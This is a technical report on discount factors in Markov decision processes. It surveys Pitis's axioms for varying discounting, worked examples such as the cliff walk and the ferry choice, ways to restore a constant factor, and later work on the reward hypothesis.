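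Some of her factors have no such meaning. In one experiment, a simulated taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, losing reward for each step and a little more for each turn. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi makes as few turns as possible on the way to the passenger and ends up facing the wrong way, for a total reward of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approaches from a better direction and the total is −7.7. The 0.1 is useful because it leads to a better route; it doesn't mean that nine journeys in ten end at the pickup or that the rest of the trip matters a tenth as much.

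### What should an agent rank?

Pitis asked which form of discounting, if any, makes sense as a standard of rationality once we set such practical considerations aside. He first decided what the agent's preferences are about. Epstein had used preferences over lotteries over programs, and for an agent the closest equivalent to a program is a trajectory, the record of what it did and what happened.

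Preferences over trajectories are problematic because the uncertainty in a trajectory is already resolved. Suppose one courier takes an icy mountain road, doesn't skid and arrives an hour early, while another takes the valley road and arrives on time. The first trip had the better outcome, but taking the valley road was the better decision. Someone asked only which trip they prefer could sensibly give either answer, and someone who gives both violates asymmetry, the first of the vNM axioms. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, repeats the objection and extends it to the independence axiom, since people often consider what might have happened when they judge what did happen.

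This shows that trajectories are usable only with an extra assumption. We could assume that only outcomes count, as economists generally do with consumption. But that is a substantive claim about what the agent cares about, and Pitis wanted to do without it.

Pitis ranks prospects, which combine a policy with a starting state, because which of two policies is better can depend on where the agent starts. The policy may be random and depend on everything that has happened since the start. The courier's question becomes whether to set out from the depot with one plan or the other.

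### Markov preference

Pitis assumes that how an agent ranks prospects from a starting state does not depend on the date or on the history that led to that state. He calls this assumption Markov preference. Clara, whose discounting changed when she ran short of money, violates it unless the state includes her bank balance. The woman who wants Thai food after Italian also violates it unless the state includes last night's dinner.

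He argues that the assumption is trivial if we consider only the agent's first moment, that it holds for the usual objectives in reinforcement learning, and that many artificial agents have no memory beyond their current state. He also shows how to make it true. He starts with preferences over pairs of a complete history and a policy, then merges two histories whenever they end in the same state and lead the agent to rank all policies in the same way. The merged groups become the new states. The woman at dinner would have three states: after Italian, after Thai and after neither. In other cases there may be infinitely many, even if the original environment had only a few.

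### The seven axioms

- Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity (Axioms 1 to 4) are the vNM axioms, applied to lotteries over prospects.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions (Axiom 5): if two policies generate exactly the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency (Axiom 6): the agent prefers "take action $a$, then follow Π" to "take action $a$, then follow Ω" exactly when, having taken $a$, it prefers Π to Ω.
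- Horizon continuity (Axiom 7): if the agent follows Π for $n$ steps and Ω from then on, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as $n$ grows.

Pitis argues for only one of the first four axioms, asymmetry. He takes all four from decision theory, where they have long been controversial, and claims only that the other three axioms add a minimal account of rational planning. Anyone who rejects expected utility can therefore reject his conclusion too.

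The bus engine illustrates Axiom 5. A manager who starts with a low-mileage engine and always replaces it at low mileage never has a high-mileage one, so what the policy prescribes for high mileage makes no difference. In the 2023 paper, Pitis defined a prospect as the process itself, which makes this axiom unnecessary.

Dynamic consistency requires preferences to stay the same before and after an action, but allows them to change once the random outcome is known. Suppose a manager keeps a low-mileage engine and, before finding out whether it has worn, prefers Π to Ω, perhaps because Π does much better if the engine is still good and only slightly worse if it isn't. The manager can then prefer Ω on discovering the wear without violating the axiom.

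Horizon continuity can refer to utility without being circular because the first four axioms already supply the utility function, and whether a sequence of utilities converges doesn't depend on the scale's origin or unit. The axiom therefore avoids the problem Bleichrodt and colleagues warned about, in which an axiom contains the formula it is meant to justify. It isn't used to derive the discount factor, but it limits how large the factor can be over the long run.

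### Deriving the factor

Suppose an agent in state $s$ is about to take action $a$ and can follow any policy $\Pi$ afterwards. Before acting, it ranks these policies by $U(s, a\Pi)$, the utility of taking $a$ and then following $\Pi$. After acting, but before learning the next state $s'$, it ranks them by the expected value of $U(s', \Pi)$. Dynamic consistency requires the two rankings to be the same.

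They agree about lotteries as well. A policy can be random, so "follow Π with probability 0.3 and Ω otherwise" is itself a policy, and the axiom covers it. Both functions are therefore expected-utility representations of a single ranking of lotteries. By the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem, they can differ only in origin and unit:

$$U(s,a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big], \qquad \Gamma(s,a) > 0.$$

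This is the generalized Bellman relation, Pitis's Theorem 3. The constant $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and the multiplier $\Gamma(s,a)$ is the discount factor.

Suppose an agent would value three policies at 2, 4 and 5 after some action. The middle value is two thirds of the way from the worst to the best, and dynamic consistency requires the same to be true before the action. If the worst and best policies are worth 2.1 and 4.5 before the action, the middle one must be worth 3.7. Each of these values equals a reward of 0.5 plus 0.8 times the policy's value after the action.

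Nothing in the argument connects this 0.8 to the multiplier for any other state or action. The proof takes one pair at a time, and for each pair it finds some positive number. Nor can we remove differences between the multipliers by choosing another scale for $U$. If we replace $U$ with $kU + b$, where $k > 0$, each multiplier stays the same and each reward becomes

$$k\,R(s,a) + b\,\big(1 - \Gamma(s,a)\big).$$

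Changing the zero point adds the same amount to every reward if the discount factor is constant, but different amounts if it varies. This can change which of two actions has the larger reward, but never which prospect is better.

Pitis calls his result a slight generalization of White's formalism because his multiplier can exceed 1. Unlike hers, however, it cannot depend on the next state, because that dependence can violate dynamic consistency. Suppose that keeping an engine leaves it good or worn with equal probability, and that the factor is 0.9 if it is good and 0.5 if it is worn. Plan A is worth 10 with a good engine and 0 with a worn one, and plan B is worth 4 and 8. Before acting, the manager prefers A, by 4.5 to 3.8. After acting, with the result still unknown, the manager prefers B, by 6 to 5. White shows how to insert an intermediate state into every transition and attach the factor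 to that state, which fixes the problem but makes the model larger, with up to 10 states instead of 2 for the bus engine.

A factor of exactly 0 also conflicts with the axiom. An agent that starts again after finishing a task will care how the new attempt goes, but a factor of 0 makes it indifferent to that attempt beforehand. Pitis represents the end of a task as a final state that repeats forever, which White wanted to avoid.

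### Coins tossed by the agent

The step from policies to lotteries depends on treating an agent's own random choices like any other gamble. It also depends on treating a coin tossed now to choose between two plans as equivalent to a plan that includes tossing the coin later. Someone who wants to learn the outcome early for its own sake, like the people in Kreps and Porteus's theory, would not accept this equivalence.

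Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, has since narrowed this step. He allows the agent to value having a choice, because it can still change its mind about an action it chooses itself but not about one imposed by chance. He now applies the vNM axioms only to deterministic policies and to lotteries in which nature selects one of those policies in advance. According to the paper, the 2019 proof of the Bellman relation works unchanged.

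It does if dynamic consistency covers nature's lotteries. However, Pitis's 2026 wording of the axiom compares only deterministic policies, which isn't enough. The person in the earlier example, who adds the square root of the future's utility to the present's utility, ranks any two deterministic policies the same way before and after acting, because taking square roots never changes an order. Yet this person doesn't multiply the future's utility by a fixed number. The axiom needs to include lotteries over policies, as the 2019 version did.

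### Comparison with Koopmans

Pitis compares dynamic consistency to stationarity, with a shared first action in place of a shared first outcome. But dynamic consistency relates rankings made at different times, while stationarity concerns rankings made on a single day. Markov preference connects the two conditions, much as time invariance does in Halevy's proof, because it makes the later ranking depend only on the state, not the date.

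| Condition on programs (Koopmans) | Counterpart for agents (Pitis) |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Dynamic consistency with Markov preference |
| The ranking of continuations does not depend on the first outcome (3b) | The same two conditions: the ranking depends on the first action only through the chances of each next state |
| Continuity | Continuity for lotteries, and horizon continuity for the distant future |
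| There is a best and a worst program | None |
| The ranking of first outcomes does not depend on what follows (3a) | None |
| The ranking of the first two outcomes does not depend on what follows (3′a) | None |

The last row explains why Pitis does not get a constant factor. Epstein needed a similar assumption to get one.

Pitis could not have used Koopmans' version unchanged, because actions change the state. For the manager with a worn engine and a constant discount factor of 0.9, the better action today depends on the policy that follows. If the policy is to replace the engine next period whatever its condition, keeping it for now is better by 0.7, since the bus will have a new engine next period either way. If the policy is to replace only worn engines, replacing now is better, by 4.31 to 4.08. An axiom that prohibited this dependence would exclude almost every interesting decision problem,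 including those with a constant factor.

A more suitable axiom would compare only actions that lead to the same next state. Suppose two garages can replace the worn engine. The fast one has a reward of −0.5 and a multiplier of 0.9, and the slow one has −0.3 and 0.81. If the renewed bus is worth 5.34, the fast garage is better, by 4.31 to 4.03. If the bus will run for only one more period and is worth 1, the slow garage is better, by 0.51 to 0.40. All seven axioms allow the preferred garage to change in this way with the value of the renewed bus.

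### Permitted but not required

Repair time is an obvious explanation for the manager's preferences about garages. If the slow repair takes two periods, its multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9, and counting those periods separately makes the factor constant again. But a manager would also satisfy the axioms by giving less weight to whatever follows one of the repairs, even if both took the same time.

They are equally satisfied by an agent with the same factor everywhere. Pitis proves this in his Theorem 5, both for a fixed factor below 1 over an endless future and for a factor of 1 in tasks that are sure to end. So the axioms give nobody a reason to adopt a variable factor. They show that an agent whose preferences call for one is not thereby irrational, at least by the standards of expected utility and consistent planning. (Pitis uses a walk along a cliff as his example of preferences that satisfy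 the axioms but fit no constant factor.)

Given this result, anyone who says that rationality requires a constant discount factor needs a further axiom and has to defend it as more than a convenience. A designer can still choose a constant factor because the agent's purpose calls for one or because it makes learning easier.

### Behind the veil of ignorance

The first four axioms apply to lotteries over all prospects, including prospects with different starting states, which no agent ever chooses between. A manager with a worn engine can choose what to do about it, but cannot choose between having a worn engine with one policy and a good engine with another. Pitis therefore imagines the agent in a state before the beginning, choosing among these lotteries without knowing where it will start. He takes this idea of a "veil of ignorance" from John Harsanyi and John Rawls, who used it to think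 about justice.

He argues that the choice is not entirely hypothetical for artificial agents. A designer can set an agent's internal state, including its beliefs about the past, and may be unsure which hardware settings correspond to which histories. This helps only a little, because the designer can't choose the state of the outside world and isn't in the same position as the machine. The comparison is easy to imagine for the bus engine, since a buyer could choose between two used buses. It is much harder to say whether one would rather start out as a healthy person with one plan for life or as a sick person with another.

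In the 2023 paper, Pitis acknowledges that without this device there is no reason to treat differences in value between starting states as meaningful. The agent can still rank policies, and lotteries over policies, from any one state, but each state may have its own unit of utility. This affects the discount factor, which converts tomorrow's units into today's.

Suppose that an agent's multiplier is 0.8 for travelling from a town to the coast, 0.9 for returning, and 0.9 for staying at the coast another period. Doubling all the utilities at the coast changes the multipliers to 0.4 for travelling there and 1.8 for returning, but it doesn't change any choice the agent could actually make. The multiplier for staying is still 0.9 and the product for the round trip is still 0.72, because the change of units cancels whenever the agent returns to where it started. If the discount factor were constant,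 a multiplier of 0.9 for staying would require a round-trip product of 0.9² = 0.81. No choice of units can produce that, so this agent's discount factor varies even if we refuse to compare utilities in the town with utilities at the coast.

The objection is therefore more damaging when states don't recur. If we follow Pitis's advice and add history to the state until Markov preference holds, the agent may never return to the same state, and then the units never cancel. In a world without chance events, we could choose the units so that every multiplier equals 0.9, or any other positive number. Pitis ran into this problem in 2023, when he studied agents whose preferences depend on history. Their discount factor was undetermined, and he left the choice of it open as a normative question.

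Even someone who accepts the veil of ignorance has to find out what an agent prefers behind it. Pitis concedes that he sees "no obvious way" to express preferences over abstract prospects empirically. Asking about the multipliers directly is also awkward, because they depend on the length of a period and small errors matter. For example, raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by 11%.

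He suggests asking instead about long-run totals, meaning how much each state counts overall, after discounting, under a given policy. If a manager starts with a good engine, replaces worn ones and has a factor of 0.9, good engines count for about 6.9 periods and worn ones for 3.1. Multiplying these by the rewards of 1 and −0.5 gives the familiar value of 5.34. Such totals may be easier to judge than a factor of 0.9, and they depend less on how finely we divide time. But they are calculated from the multipliers, so they still require a common unit for all the states.

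## 2019 to 2026: which preferences a constant factor cannot represent

A varying discount factor matters because it can produce rankings that no constant factor can, whatever the rewards. A choice between two actions is enough to show this.

### Two ways to the same island

Suppose a traveller can reach an island by ferry or by sailing boat. The rest of her holiday is worth 100 if she stays in a good house there and 0 if she stays in a bad one. The ferry has a reward of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, while the sailing boat has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5.

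| | Good house | Bad house |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 |
| Sailing boat | 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 | 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 |

She prefers the ferry if she is going to the good house and the boat if she is going to the bad one. Her preference switches when the rest of the holiday is worth 12.5. Pitis's seven axioms allow this, just as they allowed the manager's choice of garage to depend on the value of the renewed bus.

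Now suppose that a constant factor γ could represent her ranking. Let $r_F$ and $r_B$ be any rewards for the ferry and the boat, and let $V(y)$ be any value for the future $y$. The ferry's advantage is then

$$\big[r_F + \gamma V(y)\big] - \big[r_B + \gamma V(y)\big] = r_F - r_B,$$

which is the same for both houses. If the ferry is better before the good house, it must also be better before the bad one, whatever γ is and whatever numbers we give the houses. Letting the reward depend on the destination doesn't help, because both trips end on the same island.

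### The cliff example

Pitis uses a different example, in which an agent walks along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can never climb back up. Pitis gives four other plans these utilities:

| Start | Plan | Utility |
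|---|---|---|
| High | Jump to the middle path, then to the low path | 70 |
| High | Wait one step, then do the same | 60 |
| Middle | Jump to the low path | 80 |
| Middle | Wait one step, then jump | 70 |

Nothing about these numbers looks irrational. But suppose they came from an MDP with one state for each path and a constant γ. Waiting a step on the middle path brings some reward $r_M$ and leaves the walker with a plan worth 80, so $70 = r_M + 80\gamma$. In the same way, $60 = r_H + 70\gamma$ on the high path. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so staying on the middle path must be better than staying on the high path by

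$$\frac{r_M - r_H}{1-\gamma} = \frac{(70 - 80\gamma) - (60 - 70\gamma)}{1-\gamma} = 10.$$

The difference is 10 for every γ from 0 up to 1, yet the walker prefers the high path by 50:

| | Staying on the high path | Staying on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Walker's utility | 50 | 0 |
| Value with γ = 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| Value with γ = 0.875 | −10 | 0 |
| Value with γ = 0.9 | −30 | −20 |

The conflict remains even if we never compare starting on the high path with starting on the middle one, a choice that one might object no walker ever faces. In the version of the example that Pitis works out in full, jumping from the high path after 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps is worth 70, 60, 55 or 52.5. Staying there forever is worth 50, so each step of waiting multiplies the advantage of jumping over staying by 0.5. On the middle path, jumping after the same numbers of steps is worth 80, 70, 61.25 and about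 53.6, and each step of waiting multiplies the advantage over staying by 0.875. A constant factor γ cannot represent these preferences, because it would multiply the advantage by the same number on both paths.

### The same best policy with a constant factor

A constant factor can still reproduce the best policy. Pitis's Theorem 6 covers any agent that satisfies the axioms and has an optimal policy. Write $U^*(s,a)$ for the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $U^*(s)$ for the utility of acting optimally from the start. Choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and set

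$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^*(s')\big].$$

With these rewards, taking $a$ and then acting optimally is worth $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$, which equals $U^*(s,a)$. The largest of these values in each state is $U^*(s)$, so $U^*$ solves the Bellman equation for the constant factor γ. That equation has only one solution, so the optimal policy and its values are unchanged. Pitis calls the MDP with these rewards the optimizing MDP, and there is exactly one for each γ.

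The manager of the bus engine has a constant factor of 0.9, so the theorem applies there too. If we lower γ to 0.5 and keep the old rewards, replacing a worn engine stops being worthwhile. With the following rewards it remains the best choice:

| Mileage | Action | Reward with γ = 0.9 | Reward with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1 | 2.93 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | 1.64 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 1.92 |
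| High | Replace | −0.5 | 1.64 |

Replacing a worn engine and acting optimally afterwards is still worth 4.31, but never replacing it is now worth 3.85, up from 2. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains a similar construction for moving from one constant factor to another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that that construction is guaranteed to preserve only the set of optimal policies, "not the same policy ordering".

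Theorem 6 is a weak argument for constant discounting because a designer can't write down the new rewards without knowing the utility of every action followed by optimal play. A designer who knows this has already solved the problem. When γ = 0, for example, the reward for an action is $U^*(s,a)$ itself, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward acts optimally.

The theorem also implies that someone who sees an agent act optimally, but knows nothing about its rewards, can explain its behaviour with any constant factor below 1, and so can't tell whether its real factor varies. In Koopmans' setting, a person's rankings determine γ, but those rankings include programs the person would never choose.

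### Agents that never find the best policy

For policies that fall short of the best one, the optimizing MDP can give the wrong values. Pitis's Theorem 7 gives the size of the error when there are finitely many states. Let $u^*$ and $u^\pi$ be the utilities of the optimal policy and of some policy π, listed state by state, and let $v^*$ and $v^\pi$ be their values in the optimizing MDP. Then

$$u^* - u^\pi = (I - \Gamma^\pi T^\pi)^{-1}(I - \gamma T^\pi)\,(v^* - v^\pi),$$

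where $I$ is the identity matrix, $T^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under π, and $\Gamma^\pi$ is a diagonal matrix of the agent's discount factors. If the agent stays in one state forever, this becomes

$$u^* - u^\pi = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\Gamma}\,(v^* - v^\pi).$$

On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the walker appears to lose 70 − (−30) = 100 by staying on the high path instead of following the best plan from there, and 80 − (−20) = 100 by staying on the middle path. The formula multiplies the first loss by 0.1/0.5 and the second by 0.1/0.125, which gives the walker's actual losses of 20 and 80.

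An agent with no loss in the optimizing MDP therefore has no loss in utility, and for a given MDP, a small enough loss in value means a small loss in utility. How small the loss in value must be depends on the discount factors. If an agent stays where its own factor is 0.99 and the designer has chosen γ = 0.5, each unit of loss in value corresponds to 50 units of loss in utility.

The optimizing MDP can also rank the inferior policies in the wrong order. This is harmless for an agent that finds the best policy, because it never has to choose among the others. But suppose a walker on the high path has never discovered the jump from the middle path to the low one. It can stay where it is, or jump to the middle path and remain there. In Pitis's full version of the example, staying is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2, yet in the optimizing MDP jumping is worth 10 more than staying, for every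 γ. A walker guided by that MDP would jump and lose 52 units of utility.

The traveller has the same problem if she always ends up in bad houses. With γ = 0.9, the optimizing MDP assigns a reward of 5 to the ferry and −30 to the boat, because these give the correct totals of 95 and 60 when a good house follows. When a bad house follows, the ferry's total is still 35 higher, although she would be better off by 5 on the boat.

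Pitis takes this seriously because humans, the only general-purpose agents known when he wrote, often fall short of the best policy. He thinks it possible that general-purpose preferences are so complex that no intelligent agent will ever find the best policy for them. As a partial safeguard, γ can be set at least as large as every one of the agent's own factors, so that the optimizing MDP never overestimates the utility of a policy. With γ = 0.9, both of the walker's values are too low, while with γ = 0.5 staying on the middle path appears to be worth 60 when it is worth 0. But a large γ doesn't correct the order in which the MDP ranks policies. Pitis also suggests letting an agent choose a goal first and then use a separate MDP to pursue it, since people may find it easier to rank goals accurately than to rank detailed plans.

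### Carrying the discount in the state

We can also restore a constant factor while keeping the values of inferior policies. The two derivations below are original to this report, not taken from Pitis, although the second is close to a known method in operations research.

We can add to the state a number $W$ that records how heavily the agent has discounted so far. It starts at 1. After each action it changes to

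$$W' = W\,\frac{\Gamma(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

and the agent receives $W \cdot R(s,a)$ instead of $R(s,a)$. After $t$ steps, $W$ equals the product of the first $t$ values of Γ divided by $\gamma^t$. When we discount the new reward by $\gamma^t$, the powers of γ cancel:

$$\gamma^t\,W_t\,R(s_t,a_t) = \Gamma(s_0,a_0)\cdots\Gamma(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,R(s_t,a_t).$$

The two sums agree term by term along every trajectory. Their expected values therefore agree too, for every policy whose total converges.

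With γ = 0.9, the traveller arrives by ferry with $W$ = 1 and by boat with $W$ = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. The good house is worth 100 on arrival by ferry and 55.6 by boat, and discounting by a factor of 0.9 reduces these to 90 and 50. Her totals are 95 and 60, as required. The earlier proof no longer applies because the two trips now end in different states. On the cliff, the reward of 25 for staying on the high path is multiplied by $W$ at each step, giving 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on. Discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, these sum to 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50.

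Any other γ would also work, so we can no longer learn anything about the agent from its value. The same was true for the woman choosing dinners when we put her whole past into every outcome. Some values of γ are still more convenient than others. If the agent's own factor is always 0.9 and we choose γ = 0.5, $W$ grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step and reaches about 357 after ten. If γ is at least as large as every value of Γ, $W$ never exceeds 1.

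The agent doesn't need to know $W$ to decide what to do. The value of a policy from the enlarged state is $W$ times its utility from the original one, and multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number doesn't change which is best. So the traveller should make the same choices on the island whichever way she came. But recording $W$ turns the three states of the cliff into infinitely many.

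Keeping the varying factor is often simpler. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) extends the standard results on optimal policies to factors that depend on the state, the action and the next state. These results hold, for example, if every factor stays below some fixed number less than 1.

### Changing the units from state to state

If every action has a certain result, we can sometimes make the factor constant without adding anything to the state. Choose a positive number $m(s)$ for each state, and multiply every utility measured from that state by it. As with the trip between the town and the coast, this doesn't change any choice the agent can actually make. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the new utilities $\tilde{U}(s,\Pi) = m(s)\,U(s,\Pi)$ satisfy

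$$\tilde{U}(s,a\Pi) = m(s)\,R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\frac{m(s)}{m(s')}\,\tilde{U}(s',\Pi).$$

The new discount factor is therefore $\Gamma(s,a)\,m(s)/m(s')$. The values of $m$ cancel around any loop, so the product of the discount factors around the loop stays the same, although the individual factors depend on our choice of units.

Suppose a farmer discounts by 0.5 from summer to winter and by 0.8 from winter to summer. The product over a year is 0.4, whose square root is about 0.632. If we multiply all winter utilities by 0.791, both factors become 0.632. The farmer therefore makes the same choices in each season as someone with that constant factor and the rescaled winter utilities.

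The change of units does alter comparisons between starting points. If each season brings a reward of 10, starting in summer is worth 25 before and after the change, but the value of starting in winter falls from 30 to 23.7. Anyone who accepts Pitis's veil of ignorance will regard this as a change in the farmer's preferences, because behind the veil the farmer used to prefer starting in winter and now prefers summer. Anyone who rejects the veil will regard the two descriptions as equivalent.

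If an agent can travel from any state to any other, a suitable choice of units exists exactly when there is a single γ such that the factors along every loop of $n$ steps multiply to $\gamma^n$. The trip between the town and the coast failed this test. The cliff also fails, because waiting on the high path and waiting on the middle path are one-step loops with different factors, 0.5 and 0.875. If there is no way back, we also have to compare different routes between the same two states. Two routes with the same number of steps must have equal products, since any change of units affects both in the same way. The traveller's ferry and boat fail this test because their factors are 0.9 and 0.5.

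Chance makes the units harder to change. Suppose a manager keeps an engine that is equally likely to end up good or worn, and has to choose between a plan that does better if it is good and one that does better if it is worn. The choice depends on how much utility with a good engine makes up for a loss with a worn one, so doubling all the utilities for worn engines could change it. Real choices can therefore reveal the relative units of two states when a single action may lead to either, which partly answers the objection that only the veil of ignorance makes such comparisons meaningful.

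Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, deal with chance by changing the probabilities along with the units. They trace the transformation to earlier work by Veinott, who credited Alan Hoffman. In their method, the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$ becomes

$$\frac{\Gamma(x,a)\,\mu(y)}{\gamma\,\mu(x)}\,p(y \mid x,a),$$

where μ is a positive number for each state. Any probability left over goes to an extra state in which nothing more happens. Dividing the rewards in each state by $\mu(x)$ also divides the value of every policy from that state by $\mu(x)$, so all rankings from a given state stay the same. This works even if some factors exceed 1, provided that the total discounted weight on the future stays bounded under every policy.

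On the cliff, with γ = 0.9, the units can be the same on every path. Each step on the high path then has a 44% chance of ending the walk, and each wait on the middle path has about a 3% chance. Staying on the high path has the value $V = 25 + 0.9 \times 0.556 \times V$, which again gives 50. This needs only one extra state, but the probabilities are no longer those of the real cliff. Anyone who used them to predict where the walker will be in ten steps would get the wrong answer, and an agent couldn't learn them just by watching where its actions lead.

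### The smallest memory a preference needs

We could also reconcile the woman's dinners with a discounted sum by adding to the state, but in her case the addition is last night's cuisine, which she cares about. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, offers a test that distinguishes her case from the traveller's.

Haskell considers people whose preferences may depend on everything that has happened so far, and asks how much of this history their state has to contain. The horizon is finite. Two histories count as the same when they meet three conditions:

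- They end in the same physical state.
- The person finds every plan for the future exactly as good after one history as after the other.
- If the same consumption and the same next state follow both histories, the longer histories also count as the same.

A bet shows why the last condition is necessary. Suppose a man has bet on rain tomorrow in one history and has bet the same amount on sunshine in another, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. Tonight, each plan could be as good after one history as after the other. Tomorrow this will no longer be true, because he will have won in one history and lost in the other. If we had merged the two histories into one state tonight, we could not calculate tomorrow's utility from that state.

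For habits, the memory can be a single number. In one of Haskell's examples, each period's new habit is a weighted average of the old habit and current consumption. Suppose the weights are equal and the habit starts at 20. Someone who consumes 20 and then 30 ends with a habit of 25, and so does someone who consumes 40 and then 20. The order and amounts of past consumption no longer matter once we know the habit is 25.

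Haskell proves that the merged histories form the smallest state from which one can calculate the person's utilities step by step. Any other state that allows this must separate all the histories that this one separates. If the available options depend only on this state and meet some other conditions, solving a Bellman equation on the state gives a policy at least as good as any policy based on the whole history. A shopper's bank balance must therefore be included in the state if it limits what she can buy, even if it has no effect on her tastes.

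If the person whose discount factor is $1 - c/10$ has a finite horizon, what they consumed yesterday makes no difference to how good any future plan is today. By Haskell's test they need no memory, yet their discount factor varies. The test also treats the traveller who came by ferry and the traveller who came by boat as the same, because each plan on the island is as good for one as for the other. The only reason to distinguish them by recording $W$ is to make the factor constant. The woman choosing dinners, by contrast, needs her memory of last night whatever formula we use.

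The test has a similar weakness to the veil of ignorance, because it compares the same plan after two different histories, and nobody can choose between histories that have already happened. If the traveller on the island judged everything from the morning she set out, a good house would add 90 to her total after the ferry and 50 after the boat, and the test would distinguish the two histories. Haskell assumes that people have preferences of this kind and uses a fixed utility scale for them.

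An agent may also be unable to discover which histories it can merge. In *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study problems in which part of the state is hidden and each visible move rearranges the hidden part in a fixed way. They merge hidden conditions that bring the same rewards now and lead to merged conditions later. In one test problem, this reduces 216 states to 25 without changing any optimal value. But they prove that no method can always recover the merged states from passive records of past behaviour, because those records may never include the action needed to tell two conditions apart.

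### Which cases a fuller state removes

Whether a given kind of discount factor can express a task depends on how the states are defined. White shows this with the taxi. If the factor is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, instead of only at the moment of pickup, the taxi never delivers the passenger. It drives one square away and back forever, because each return cuts off all its later losses. Adding a separate state for the pickup would prevent this.

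The value of a constant factor also depends on how the states are defined. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a standard way to make rewards depend only on the current state by inserting an extra state into every transition. Rewards then arrive every other step, so γ has to become √γ. A factor of 0.9 becomes about 0.949, although the agent's preferences are the same.

If we allow any addition to the state, a constant factor can reproduce every total in this section, and saying that it cannot represent a preference means nothing. The statement has content once we fix the states. A reasonable choice is to include the physical facts, such as how long an action takes, and whatever memory Haskell's test requires:

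| Preference | What the state must include | Can the factor be constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Disliking the same cuisine two nights running | Last night's cuisine | Yes |
| Judging consumption against a habit | The current habit | Yes |
| Discounting the boat more because it takes about 6.6 days and the ferry takes one | The time left at sea | Yes, at 0.9 a day |
| Discounting the boat more although it is as fast as the ferry | Nothing extra | No |
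| The walker's preferences on the cliff | The current path | No |
| A factor of $1 - c/10$ | Nothing extra | No |

In the last three rows, getting a constant factor requires either adding something the agent doesn't care about or changing the probabilities. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that the range of possible goals is much wider when rewards may depend on more than the current state. Anyone who claims that a constant factor is general enough for rational preferences therefore has to specify the states, then explain why the preferences in those three rows are mistaken.

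## 2022 to 2025: the exact condition for a discounted reward

Pitis showed that an agent can satisfy his axioms with either a constant or a varying discount factor. Researchers later looked for a single condition that, added to the vNM axioms, holds exactly when preferences amount to a discounted sum of rewards. They were addressing the reward hypothesis, computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives at each step.

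### Lotteries over trajectories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, apply the vNM axioms to lotteries over finite trajectories, which are sequences of transitions (a state, an action and the next state). They consider three possible extra axioms. The table lists these from weakest to strongest, where $t$ is a transition and $\tau$ is the trajectory that follows it.

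| Extra axiom | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Putting the same past before two lotteries that start from the same state does not change their ranking | $u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + \Gamma(t)\,u(\tau)$, with $\Gamma(t) > 0$ |
| Additivity | Changing the past that two lotteries share does not change their ranking, even if they contain that past only with some probability and also differ in what happens otherwise | $u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + u(\tau)$ |
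| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | The value of the final state minus the value of the starting state |

Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine.

The multiplier in the first row comes from the uniqueness of vNM utility, as in Epstein's and Pitis's proofs. Unlike Pitis's multiplier, it can depend on the next state, because memorylessness applies only to comparisons between lotteries that start from the same state. The manager can therefore prefer plan A before keeping an engine and plan B afterwards, while still not knowing whether the engine has worn.

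Additivity removes discounting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover a constant discount factor by changing the environment instead of the preferences. Like White, they treat the factor as the chance that the process continues. This gives the right formula, but not the conditions under which an agent that is sure to continue would discount at a constant rate.

### Temporal γ-indifference

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a ranking of lotteries over finite histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a transition is one observation followed by one action. The ranking does not depend on the environment, so it includes histories that could never occur.

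The vNM axioms alone make the reward hypothesis true in a trivial way. At each step, we can simply pay the agent the amount by which that step has raised the utility of its history. But working out this payment may require a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues add a condition that allows the reward to depend only on the latest transition. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the transition $t$ placed before each of its histories. For every transition $t$ there must be a number $\Gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

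$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\Gamma(t)}.$$

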